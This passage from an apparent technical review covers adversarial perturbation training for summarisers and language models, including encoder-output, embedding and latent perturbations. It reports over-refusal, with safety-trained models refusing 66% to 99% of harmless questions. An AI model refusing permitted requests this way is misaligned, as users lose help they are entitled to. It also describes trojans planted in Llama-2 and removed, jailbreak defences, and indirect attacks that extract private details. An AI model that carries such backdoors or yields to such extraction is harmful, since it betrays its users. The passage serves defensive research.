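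Gupta and colleagues report neither the length of the summaries nor the arousal per word, but the ROUGE-1 score makes it unlikely that shortening alone explains the result at ε = 0.01. This argument assumes that ordinary summaries are about as long as the references and that the score is the usual F1, which combines precision (the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the summary covers). A summary a quarter as long as the reference has a recall of at most 0.25, so even with perfect precision its F1 would be at most 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, or 40 on the usual scale. AdvSumm scored 41.07, although its summaries certainly contained some words that the references lack. At ε = 0.1, the score was only 14.52, so the summaries could have been very short or broken.

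The lexicon also ignores context. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a summary scored zero for positive arousal, although they considered its title, "Trump to End DACA", slanted.

The sweep's scores for ε = 0 and ε = 0.01 are identical to those Gupta and colleagues report for the test set, so they seem to have run the sweep on test data. If they also used it to choose ε, their results on Multi-Neus are somewhat too favourable. The sweep also tests only radii a factor of ten apart. Most of the drop in arousal occurs between 0.001 and 0.01, and an intermediate value such as 0.003 might have kept more of the summary quality.

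### Escaping a fixed radius by growing

A model can make a perturbation of fixed radius ε harmless by enlarging H, which raises r and so lowers the relative size ε/r.

Miyato and colleagues anticipated this for word embeddings and normalised them. With $f_j$ for the relative frequency of word j in the training texts, they replaced each embedding $v_k$ by

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2 ,$$

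where the squares, the root and the division apply to each coordinate separately. If training multiplies all embeddings by 10, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the normalised embeddings stay the same. Rare words can still grow, because they hardly affect the variance. A word that makes up one in a million tokens can have a coordinate of 100 and add only 0.01 to a variance of 1.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) dropped this normalisation when fine-tuning pre-trained language models with perturbed embeddings. These models were pre-trained with embeddings at their original scale, so normalising the embeddings would disturb what the models have learned.

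The encoder output already passes through a normalisation step. In T5, the last operation of the encoder turns each token's vector z into

$$h_j = \gamma_j\, \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} z_k^2}} ,$$

where the gains $\gamma_j$ are learned weights, one per column. If all gains are 1, every row of H has length √768 = 27.7, whatever the earlier layers compute. Growth in those layers therefore has no effect on the size of H, and a rare token can't outgrow the others as it can in Miyato and colleagues' scheme. But the gains apply to all tokens, and nothing in the formula limits them. If they all rise to 10, every row has length 277. The encoder can also raise only some gains and store the important information in those columns, where a perturbation of ε per entry matters less.

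BART's normalisation subtracts the mean of each encoder output vector and adds a learned bias. The bias increases every vector's L2 norm without adding information about the text, so the norm can overstate how robust the vector is to perturbation.

How much the gains can grow depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Gupta and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00005, and AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Multi-Neus has 2,453 training examples, so ten passes with a batch size of 8, for example, would take about 3,070 updates, and a gain could grow by roughly 0.15. That is a 15% increase if the gain starts at 1, but a much larger percentage if it starts near 0.1. Wu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 and 50,000 updates for T5 in FRSUM, so the gains could grow far more there.

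DeepSC scales the transmitted signal to an average power of 1 per entry, so a fixed radius is safer if the perturbation comes after this scaling. A radius of 0.3 is then always 30% of the size of a typical entry, and the network can't reduce that percentage by producing larger numbers.

### Relative radii

Another remedy is to set the radius in proportion to the size of the representation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) does this for the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small, a language model without a separate encoder. It limits the L2 norm of each token's perturbation to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average norm of the token embeddings, recomputed for each group of 16 sequences.

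Elimadi combined each radius with two weights for the adversarial loss, 0.2 and 0.5, with the clean loss making up the rest:

| Relative radius | Weight of adversarial loss | Rise in loss under ten-step attack | Difference between one-step and ten-step attack | Later-year score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 0.609 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 0.559 |
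| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.104 | 0.584 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.057 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 0.554 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 0.442 |

The later-year score measures whether the model gives more probability to years after a start year named in the text than to earlier ones. It fell steadily as the models became more robust. On a second task, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, all seven models had an accuracy between 99.4% and 99.6%. Testing only the second task would have suggested that a larger radius does not reduce performance.

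The table also shows that a smaller loss weight can offset a larger radius. A 5% radius with a weight of 0.5 and a 10% radius with a weight of 0.2 gave almost the same robustness and almost the same later-year score. The best ε for one loss may therefore not be the best for another. AdvSumm trains on the adversarial loss alone (a weight of 1), so it may need a smaller radius than a method that mixes in the clean loss.

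These percentages are at most a starting point for perturbing the encoder output, because embeddings and encoder outputs have different geometries and GPT-2 Small was trained on a billion tokens of general text rather than a few thousand summaries.

### Schedules, starting points and step sizes

Some methods vary the size of the perturbation during training. Wu and colleagues increased FRSUM's radius in steps to make the task harder over time. To save time, they applied the method to a model already close to convergence. They did not compare the increasing radius with a constant one.

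FreeLB trains on perturbations of several sizes in each update. It takes K inner steps and averages the weight gradients computed at each step. Zhu and colleagues regard this as training against up to K different radii at once. The weight gradients take almost no extra computation, because each inner step needs a backward pass anyway.

FreeLB also adjusts its initial perturbation for the length of the text. It draws each entry at random between −ε and ε and divides the matrix by √(nd), which gives the perturbation a norm of about ε/√3, or 0.58ε, for any text. Without the division, the norm would grow with the length of the text and soon exceed the ball's radius.

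The pseudocode for AdvSeq, by Wu and colleagues, omits this division. It draws each entry between −0.01 and 0.01, which for 512 tokens in BART-large gives a starting perturbation of length 4.18, although the radius is 0.2. The algorithm then adds a gradient step of length 0.4 and shrinks the sum to length 0.2. The component along the gradient then has a length of only about 0.019, and the rest is noise. The predicted rise in the loss is still about 70 times that from typical random noise of the same total length, but only a tenth of that from a pure gradient step of that length.

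On the target side, the same start is much shorter. For a 25-token summary, its length is 0.92, and about 0.08 of the final perturbation's length of 0.2 lies along the gradient, four times as much as on the source side. If the program follows the pseudocode, this may be one reason why removing the target perturbation lowered ROUGE-L more than removing the source perturbation did. But the program may instead scale the start as FreeLB does, and the released numbers aren't enough to tell which it does.

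AdvSeq's step size of 0.4 is twice its radius. From a start near zero, this makes no difference, because the projection shortens any step longer than 0.2 to the same perturbation. With several inner steps, the ratio of step size to radius matters more:

| Method | Step size divided by radius | Inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.25 | 10 |
| DeepSC, comparison of norms | 0.33 | 3 |
| AdvSeq | 2 | 1 |
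| DeepSC, comparison of layers | 3.3 | 5 |

Elimadi's ten steps can cover 2.5 times the radius in total, enough to reach the edge from any starting point and then move along it. The three steps in DeepSC's comparison of norms reach the edge only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Slim and colleagues chose the oversized step for the comparison of layers so that every step would use the full radius.

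### Choosing ε on validation data

Miyato and colleagues chose ε separately for each dataset and method by its performance on validation data. For text generation, a fuller procedure could look like this:

1. Measure r, the root mean square of the entries of H, on validation texts. Subtract the average row first, because an offset that all tokens share says nothing about the text.
2. Fix the norm, the loss and the loss weight. Then train one model without a perturbation and several with relative radii such as 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. For an L∞ bound, ε is r times this share. For a Frobenius bound, multiply by √(nd) as well, with n for the length of each text.
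3. Let every model summarise unperturbed validation texts. Record ROUGE, factual consistency, the length of the summaries and the measure that the training should improve. If that measure is arousal, divide it by the number of words.
4. Attack each model with one inner step and with ten. Elimadi accepted a model only if the two losses differed by at most 0.10. An earlier model, trained from scratch with one-step perturbations, had a loss of 1.20 under the attack used in training and 24.70 under ten steps.
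5. Train a control model on random noise with the same total L2 size. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, every adversarial method did better than its random counterpart. If the control does equally well, the gradient adds nothing at that radius.
6. Measure r again after training. If it has doubled, the relative radius has halved, and the model may owe part of its robustness to scale.
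7. Select ε by a rule set in advance, and only then use the test data.

The rule for choosing the perturbation radius ε should limit the loss of quality, because choosing by arousal score alone would lead to the largest radius. In AdvSumm's sweep, a limit of one ROUGE-1 point selects ε = 0.001, which lowers summed arousal by 16%, while a limit of four points selects ε = 0.01.

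## Which layer to perturb, with and without a separate encoder

When the source text is long, computing a perturbation takes the least computation at the encoder output. Two studies compared this layer with others, and both got better results by perturbing an earlier layer. One study measured the quality of ordinary summaries, and the other measured resistance to attack.

### The layer sweep on BART

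Wu and colleagues looked for the best layer for AdvGrad, the continuous perturbation in AdvSeq. Their BART model has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. If the word embeddings count as layer 0, layer 12 of the encoder is the encoder output H. They trained a model on XSum for each even-numbered encoder layer from 0 to 12, applying the source perturbation at that layer and leaving the target perturbation at the embeddings. ROUGE-L rose up to layer 8 and then fell towards layer 12.

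The decoder showed the same pattern when they moved the target perturbation instead, with a sharp drop at decoder layer 12. They attribute the drop to this layer being followed only by the word prediction layer. That reason doesn't apply to H, which has the whole decoder after it. A second inner step helped only at decoder layers 0, 2 and 4.

The fall after encoder layer 8 may occur because fewer encoder layers process the perturbed vectors. The four encoder layers above layer 8 can learn to dampen a perturbation made there, but no encoder layer can do this for a perturbation at H. This can't be the whole explanation, because perturbing the embeddings would then work best. The length of the vectors may also matter. If Wu and colleagues kept the radius at 0.2 throughout, the perturbation was relatively larger at layers with shorter vectors.

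The sweep is only weak evidence against perturbing the encoder output. Removing the source perturbation lowered ROUGE-L by just 0.11, so the differences between encoder layers may be small too. Wu and colleagues also scored the sweep only by ROUGE-L on ordinary articles, which measures neither robustness nor factual errors.

Perturbing layer 8 also takes more computation than perturbing H, because each inner step has to pass through the top third of the encoder. In the earlier count for a 500-token article, with an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, perturbing H takes 17% more arithmetic than ordinary fine-tuning, perturbing layer 8 takes 44% more, and perturbing the embeddings takes 100% more.

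### Three attack points in DeepSC

Slim and colleagues measured robustness directly. Their model, DeepSC, has to reproduce a sentence at the far end of a radio channel:

1. An embedding layer turns each token into 128 numbers.
2. Three encoder layers produce the encoder output, again with 128 numbers per token.
3. A further layer, the channel encoder, compresses each token's vector to 16 numbers, and the transmitter sends them.
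4. The channel adds random noise.
5. The receiver expands the 16 numbers back to 128, and three decoder layers predict the original sentence.

The sentences had 4 to 30 tokens and came from the European Parliament or, in a separate experiment, the UK Parliament. Slim and colleagues trained four models, perturbing the embeddings in the first, the encoder output in the second, the 16-number layer in the third, and both the embeddings and the encoder output in the fourth. They then attacked every model at each of the three points, with an L∞ radius of 0.3. In their scenario, the attacker controls software inside the transmitter, such as tampered firmware.

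Their measure is BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that counts only single words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives approximate scores for the European Parliament sentences, partly calculated from the changes that Slim and colleagues report:

| Layer perturbed in training | No attack | Attack on embeddings | Attack on encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
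| Encoder output | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

An attack on the encoder output left the ordinary model's output almost unusable, with a score of 0.10. Encoder-output training raised the score to 0.64, the largest gain from any defence that trains at the layer under attack. But the same training made the model much worse against attacks on the embeddings, where it scored 0.444 below the ordinary model overall and 0.587 below it on the UK sentences.

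Embedding-level training helped against both attacks. Under attack on the encoder output, it gained 0.615, compared with 0.537 for encoder-output training, and it reduced quality on clean sentences less. In this experiment, the model trained at the embeddings scored higher in every column.

It leads under the encoder attack because it starts from a higher score. The attack lowers its score by 0.19, from 0.91 to 0.72, but lowers the score of the model trained at the encoder output by only 0.10, from 0.74 to 0.64. Encoder-output training therefore made the model less sensitive to changes in H but left it with much lower clean quality. A smaller training radius might have preserved more of that quality, but Slim and colleagues compared the layers only at a radius of 0.3.

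Joint training computes two independent perturbations for each batch, one at the embeddings and one at the encoder output. The resulting model gained about as much under encoder attacks as the model trained only at the encoder output, and it avoided much of the harm under embedding attacks. However, joint training loses the computational advantage of encoder-output training, because perturbing the embeddings requires passes through the whole encoder.

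Attacks on the 16-number layer did little. The ordinary model still scored 0.96, and adversarial training at this layer gained at most 0.02. Slim and colleagues credit the compression, which leaves the attacker an eighth as many numbers to change and a smaller gradient. Ordinary training may also have helped, because every model had trained with random channel noise. At the test's noise level, this noise is roughly 0.35 per transmitted number. Random noise is a far weaker test than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, but it enters the network at almost the same point.

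The damage budget ranked these three layers correctly, but this is modest support, because a random guess would do so one time in six. The budget also covers only attacks on the ordinary model, so it would not have predicted that training at the most vulnerable layer makes another layer more vulnerable.

All these results are for a channel with steady signal strength. When the signal strength also varied at random (Rayleigh fading), encoder-output training gained less under encoder attack (0.155, down from 0.537) and lost less under embedding attack (0.066, down from 0.444).

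### Why the protection transfers in one direction

Perturbing the embeddings also changes the encoder output H, so embedding-level training trains both the encoder and the decoder on perturbed inputs. Encoder-output training perturbs only the decoder's input, because the encoder always receives the original text.

Suppose the encoder triples the size of every perturbation, so that a perturbation of 0.3 at the embeddings changes H by 0.9. A model trained with perturbations of 0.3 at the embeddings has then learned to handle changes of 0.9 in H, so an attack of 0.3 on H is mild by comparison. If the model is instead trained with perturbations of 0.3 at H, an attack of 0.3 on the embeddings changes the decoder's input by three times as much as the perturbations in training did.

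This explains why encoder-output training would help little against embedding attacks, but not why it does harm. Lost clean quality accounts for 0.26 of the 0.444. The rest comes from greater sensitivity to the embedding attack, which lowers the ordinary model's score by 0.29 and the score of the model trained at H by 0.47.

The cause may be that the encoder has learned to push the vectors of similar tokens far apart, so that a change of 0.3 in H can't turn one into another. A small change to an embedding could then move a token's vector a long way in H. Growth of H alone can't be the cause, because scaling up H and adjusting the decoder's weights to match would leave the damage from an embedding attack unchanged.

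Slim and colleagues note that no unprotected layers come before the embeddings, but they leave explanations based on amplification to future work. Researchers could test for amplification directly by adding the same small perturbations to each trained model's embeddings and measuring how much H changes relative to the distances between different tokens in H. The question matters for text models because a changed word also enters the network at the embeddings, although Slim and colleagues did not test token-level attacks.

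### The same layers in a classifier

Which layer is most vulnerable depends on the task. In Slim and colleagues' sentiment classifier, attacks on the embeddings caused nearly all the damage. The tasks may differ because reconstruction needs the identity of every token, while a classifier needs only one fact about the whole sentence and can average over its tokens.

The constant answers described earlier for encoder-output training also appeared after embedding-level training and joint training on both SST2 and YELP, so the collapse is not specific to perturbing the encoder output. Slim and colleagues confirmed the collapse inside the network with the Fisher ratio, which is the squared distance between the two classes' average encoder outputs divided by the spread within the classes. The ratio was between 1.6 and 3.4 in working classifiers and below 0.001 in collapsed ones.

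Only adversarial training at the 16-dimensional layer produced a working classifier, with an accuracy of 84% to 89%. Attacks on the embeddings harmed this classifier more than the ordinary one. Slim and colleagues conjecture that a task with four or more classes, or a perturbation radius of 0.1 or less, would prevent the collapse seen at the other layers.

How much of this carries over to summarisation is uncertain. DeepSC is one small model with three encoder and three decoder layers, and its task is to copy its input. A summariser can lose some detail in H and still write a good summary, so its performance on clean inputs could drop less. AdvSumm's nominal perturbation radius is also much smaller.

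### Encoder-decoder models in 2026

Perturbing the encoder output is an option only in models that have an encoder, and these are now a minority among text generators. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that the Granite 4.2 and Gemma 4 families are decoder-only and that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-5. T5Gemma 2 has up to 4 billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder, while the largest model in the study has 550 billion.

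Google's recent encoder-decoder models start from decoder-only ones. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes copying the weights of a trained decoder-only model into both halves and then continuing training. After instruction tuning, the converted Gemma 2 models did substantially better than their decoder-only counterparts, and they gave better quality for the same inference compute. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 to build T5Gemma 2, which handles texts of up to 128,000 tokens although its training sequences had only 16,000. They suggest that the separate encoder helps with long inputs.

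Encoder-output training also saves the most computation on long inputs. It would work on T5Gemma 2 without modification, because the encoder output still enters every decoder layer. Experiments with it so far have used older models (BART, T5, Flan-T5 and DeepSC).

### Latent adversarial training in decoder-only models

A decoder-only model processes the source text and the output as one sequence, with one stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Output tokens get information about the source through self-attention, which uses the source tokens' vectors at the same depth.

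A model without a separate encoder therefore has no single matrix equivalent to H. If it has 32 layers, it has 32 successive representations of the source text, and each layer uses a different one. If a perturbation changes the source vectors after layer 4, layers 5 to 32 use perturbed representations, but the first four layers have already passed some unperturbed information to the output tokens. In an encoder-decoder model, perturbing H affects everything the decoder receives about the source.

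The general method is latent adversarial training, which perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input. Researchers had used it on image networks since 2018. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, brought it to larger language models. They write f for the layers up to the perturbed one and g for the layers after it:

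$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

If f is an encoder and g a decoder, this is encoder-output training. Casper and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to correct harmful behaviour that developers don't know about and have no example inputs for. They did not expect an attacker to reach the hidden layers, but they hypothesised that such behaviour is easier to trigger from a hidden layer, where the model represents concepts more abstractly, than by searching for the right text.

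After each attack, they also clipped every perturbed value to the range of the unperturbed values in the batch, so that the attack could not push the network into states far from anything it normally produces. They also tried adjusting the radius to the typical spread of each unit, and found no clear difference from the unadjusted one.

For text generation, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable texts and planted eight trojans, keywords that make the model write a fixed piece of nonsense. They then continued training on only 10,000 desirable texts, with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial at layer 4 of 32, adversarial at the embeddings, or random in a hidden layer. They tested how much the model forgot the undesirable texts and the trojans without getting worse on desirable texts.

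On BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmless or harmful, perturbing layer 4 instead of the embeddings gave better trade-offs for forgetting undesirable texts but worse ones for forgetting trojans. On a dataset from Anthropic, perturbing layer 4 was better for trojans, and the methods hardly differed on undesirable texts. With some settings, all three kinds of perturbation made a trojan more persistent, even though the training data contained no trojans.

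In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, perturbing layer 3 of 24 improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings. Casper and colleagues chose the hidden layers by trying several, which gave latent training an extra setting to tune and could account for a difference of that size. They describe latent training as sensitive to the choice of layer and harder to configure than embedding-level training.

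### Perturbations aimed at a particular wrong answer

Casper and colleagues' perturbation makes the correct text less probable but doesn't favour any particular wrong text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) developed a targeted form, in which the perturbation also makes a chosen bad answer more probable. They used it to make models more resistant to harmful requests, remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and make models forget dangerous knowledge.

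*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \varepsilon}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big),$$

where y is the harmless answer and ỹ the harmful one. Suppose that the loss is 1.2 for the harmless answer and 2.0 for the harmful one, a difference of −0.8. A perturbation that changes the losses to 1.8 and 1.1 raises the difference to 0.7, and the model would now prefer the harmful answer. The outer step changes the weights so that the harmless answer becomes more probable again and the harmful one less probable.

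The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the objective by making the harmful answer less probable long after its probability is negligible, and this can damage the model's other abilities. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) avoids this problem with the loss −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss is 2.3 when P is 0.9, 0.1 when P is 0.1, and almost zero below that, so making an already unlikely answer even less likely barely reduces it. The paper also adds a KL term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

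A summarisation version could take the reference summary as y and the same summary with a wrong name as ỹ. FRSUM is similar, but its inner step only lowers the probability of the correct span and doesn't raise that of a chosen wrong one.

### Which layers work best without an encoder

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, perturbed one layer at a time. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to 66 unflattering statements such as "I insult people", while the perturbation pushed the model towards agreeing. They then measured how often the trained model complied with harmful requests. Perturbing a layer between 8 and 16 reduced compliance most, and perturbing only the embeddings or only the final layers was much less effective.

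These results can be compared with those for BART by counting BART's encoder and decoder as one stack of 24 layers:

| Model | Layers | Perturbed layer | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, injury classifier | 24 | 3, chosen after a search | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 4, chosen after a search | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8 to 16, best single layers | 22% to 44% |
| BART, best encoder layer | 24 | 8 | 33% |
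| BART, encoder output | 24 | 12 | 50% |

By this count, the encoder output is in the middle of the network, so the poor results for final layers in decoder-only models are not evidence against perturbing it. The best layers were all somewhat earlier than the middle. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things and because BART's target text enters only at the decoder. In an image network, Casper and colleagues perturbed a layer close to the end.

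Merzouk and colleagues attribute the advantage of middle layers to their representations, which go beyond the wording of the text but do not yet determine the output. Their final method perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, which reached the same level of safety in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer. Perturbing a second layer also helped in DeepSC's joint training.

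They used an L2 radius of 6 and 16 inner steps, and found little further benefit from raising the radius above 1. The step size may be the reason. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses the same radius and number of steps in a similar setup, with a step size of 0.001. If each step moves every number by about that much, 16 steps change a token's vector of 4,096 numbers by at most about 1 in L2 norm, so a radius of 6 per token would never limit the perturbation.

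In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the layer at which a model is trained to resist the perturbation. They froze a classifier built on Pythia-1.4B and trained only a small correction to the vectors at one layer. The correction worked at an early or middle layer but was largely ineffective at a very late one. They argue that by then the perturbation has spread through too many layers for a small correction to remove it.

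Correcting more tokens also helped. When an attacker appended damaging tokens to the text, 61% of attacks succeeded if the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% if it covered the last 20, because attention carries the damage over from uncorrected tokens. Encoder-output training with FGSM avoids this problem because it perturbs every token the decoder attends to.

He and colleagues also compared full latent training with embedding-level training on three classifiers. Gradient-guided attacks succeeded less often after latent training (2% against 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10% against 35% for Qwen-2.5-3B, and 14% against 19% for Pythia-1.4B). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, because latent training updated all the model's weights, while embedding-level training updated less than 1% as many.

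### Computation and side effects

Latent training in decoder-only models takes much less computation than training on token-level attacks. In He and colleagues' experiments, a method that maintains a pool of token-level attacks needed 5 to 22 times as much computation per training step. Eight inner steps still account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent training, because each one requires a forward and a backward pass through a large model.

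To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, He and colleagues computed the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, with the least important quarter of its feed-forward units removed. This saved about 20% of the arithmetic per training step, but the share of successful attacks on Pythia-1.4B rose from 26% to 33%. When they removed half of the units, the share rose to 89%, so perturbations from the smaller copy no longer prepared the full model for attacks. Encoder-output training in summarisation needs such a copy less, because the step that computes the perturbation already skips the encoder.

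*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) skips the inner step and adds random perturbations at selected layers for only 20 training steps. It then averages the new weights with the original ones to preserve the model's general abilities. One could try the same averaging on a summariser that has lost quality through encoder-output training. Adversarial perturbations are a better choice than random ones when there is enough compute. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, they usually gave better trade-offs when applied at a well-chosen layer.

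Latent training can also make a model behave too uniformly. Merzouk and colleagues gave their models 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the version trained on the 66 statements refused 66%, and a version with standard targeted training on harmful requests refused 99%. This resembles the collapse of DeepSC's classifiers, since a model that refuses everything is also hard to perturb into a harmful answer. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that perturbing layer 4 of Llama-2-7B concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions than ordinary safety training did.

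Duddu and He studied the application closest to summarisation, in which a model answers questions about a private document without revealing its names and other sensitive details. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Questions designed to extract the details succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases before training and in 11% to 18% afterwards. The quality of answers to ordinary questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.02 to 0.07.

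However, leakage rose for ordinary questions, from at most 2% to between 5% and 9%. In a second task, where the model searches a database, Duddu and He also asked for the details indirectly, for instance by having the model describe them or spell them out. Latent training raised the success rate of these requests from 61% to 89% for Gemma 2, well beyond the variation between runs. For the other two models, the rate fell from 94% to 23% and from 100% to 11%. As in DeepSC, training against one kind of disturbance made a model more vulnerable to another.

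## Measured effects on bias and factual errors in summaries

Two studies perturbed the encoder output of standard summarisation models and measured errors in the summaries. AdvSumm (2025) did this to reduce bias, and FRSUM (2022) to reduce wrong names and numbers. These problems overlap. *Investigating Gender Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that where bias occurred, it often came with hallucinations, which are statements that the source text does not support. The study found no evidence that summarisers treat people as more or less important because of their gender.

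### Bias as a failure to generalise

Gupta and colleagues trace bias to correlations in the training data. Most people with Japanese names in the data are Japanese, so a model can learn to infer nationality from a name. This inference fails for an article about a French athlete with a Japanese name. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe bias as a failure to generalise from common groups to others. Because earlier research had found that training against small input perturbations can help models generalise to new kinds of data, they expected adversarial training to reduce bias too.

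If this is right, one method could reduce many kinds of bias without lists of biased words, labels for groups of people or extra data. But replacing one name with another may change H by much more than ε, so the idea has to be tested.

### Invented nationalities

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, built a test from Wikipedia biographies. They replaced the person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. In one case, they put the name Naoki Tsukahara into the biography of Antoine Richard, a former French sprinter. BART wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

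BART learned such associations during pre-training. When Ladhak and colleagues had the pre-trained model complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of", it chose the right country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Summaries also contained more invented nationalities for countries where the model was more accurate on this test, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on XSum and tested them on 71,763 altered biographies. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a wrong nationality, by the origin of the inserted name:

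| Model | ROUGE-1 on XSum | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.45 | 0.84 | 7.55 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 5.61 |
| BART with back-translation | 41.91 | 1.08 | 4.75 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 40.02 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.76 |
| Flan-T5 | 39.99 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 37.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

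AdvSumm lowered BART's overall error rate by 69%, compared with 29% for back-translation. It did not distribute the errors more evenly across names, as the rate for Asian names was 2.4 times the overall rate before adversarial training and 2.5 times after. Ladhak and colleagues had seen the same pattern with other training methods and suggested that a more even distribution may require changes to pre-training.

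For Flan-T5, the difference between 0.76% and 0.72% is about 30 summaries, which could be due to chance. ROUGE-1 still fell by 2.13 points, so adversarial training reduced quality without a measurable benefit. Ordinary Flan-T5 had almost the same ROUGE-1 score as adversarially trained BART (39.99 and 40.02), but its summaries contained invented nationalities less than half as often. On this test, switching from BART to Flan-T5 would have helped more than training BART adversarially.

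BART's rate may also have fallen simply because the model copied more from the source or mentioned nationality less often, not because it became more robust. Models that copy more invent fewer nationalities. In Ladhak and colleagues' experiments, the summariser PEGASUS copied passages of 8.5 tokens on average and gave a wrong nationality for 4.6% of Asian names, while BART copied passages of 2.0 tokens and gave a wrong nationality for 27.1%. Gupta and colleagues report neither the amount of copying nor how often the summaries state the correct nationality.

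Restricting which weights change during fine-tuning also reduces these errors. When Ladhak and colleagues trained only adapters, small layers added to a frozen network, BART's overall error rate fell from 12.87% to 6.71%, and ROUGE-L fell from 36.38 to 35.11. Training only the last decoder layer reduced the error rate to 4.55%, but ROUGE-L fell to 32.63. AdvSumm's proportional reduction is slightly larger than either of these, but nobody has compared the methods from the same starting model.

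### Political framing

For the second test, the models summarised the political news articles in Multi-Neus. Summed arousal, the lexicon-based measure of charged wording, fell for both models:

| Model | Summed arousal | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART with back-translation | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.84 | 41.07 |

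Only AdvSumm had a lower bias score than its own starting model. Gupta and colleagues applied back-translation to BART, which scored slightly lower without it. But both methods scored lower than ordinary Flan-T5, and they take this as support for their idea that robustness reduces bias.

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the arousal score with a filter that Gupta and colleagues leave out of their description. The filter ignores every word that also occurs in the neutral reference summary, so a summary of a riot isn't penalised for the word "riot" if the reference uses it too. Gupta and colleagues probably applied the filter, because their generated summary about the end of DACA, an immigration programme, has a positive arousal of zero even though it contains "protects" and "young". A lexicon would normally rate both words as pleasant, but the filter would have removed them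 because the reference contains them too.

Lee and colleagues checked the score against human judgement on 50 pairs of summaries. In 80% of pairs, most annotators considered the higher-scoring summary more biased, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the score as a rough measure of slant, but a lower score does not mean a summary is more accurate. Their method reduced summed arousal from 2.85 to 2.53, but a question-answering measure of factual consistency also fell, from 58.50% to 45.95%. Gupta and colleagues did not measure factual consistency on these articles.

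### The claim that quality does not suffer

With AdvSumm, ROUGE-1 fell in all four comparisons, by 2.1 to 3.7 points. This contradicts the claim in Gupta and colleagues' abstract that AdvSumm reduces bias "without compromising summarization quality". Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge the loss and describe it as a known drawback of adversarial training.

Some of the loss may be harmless. Many reference summaries in XSum contain facts that are missing from the article, so a model that stops adding such facts produces summaries that overlap less with the references. Human ratings could show whether quality also fell, but Gupta and colleagues report none.

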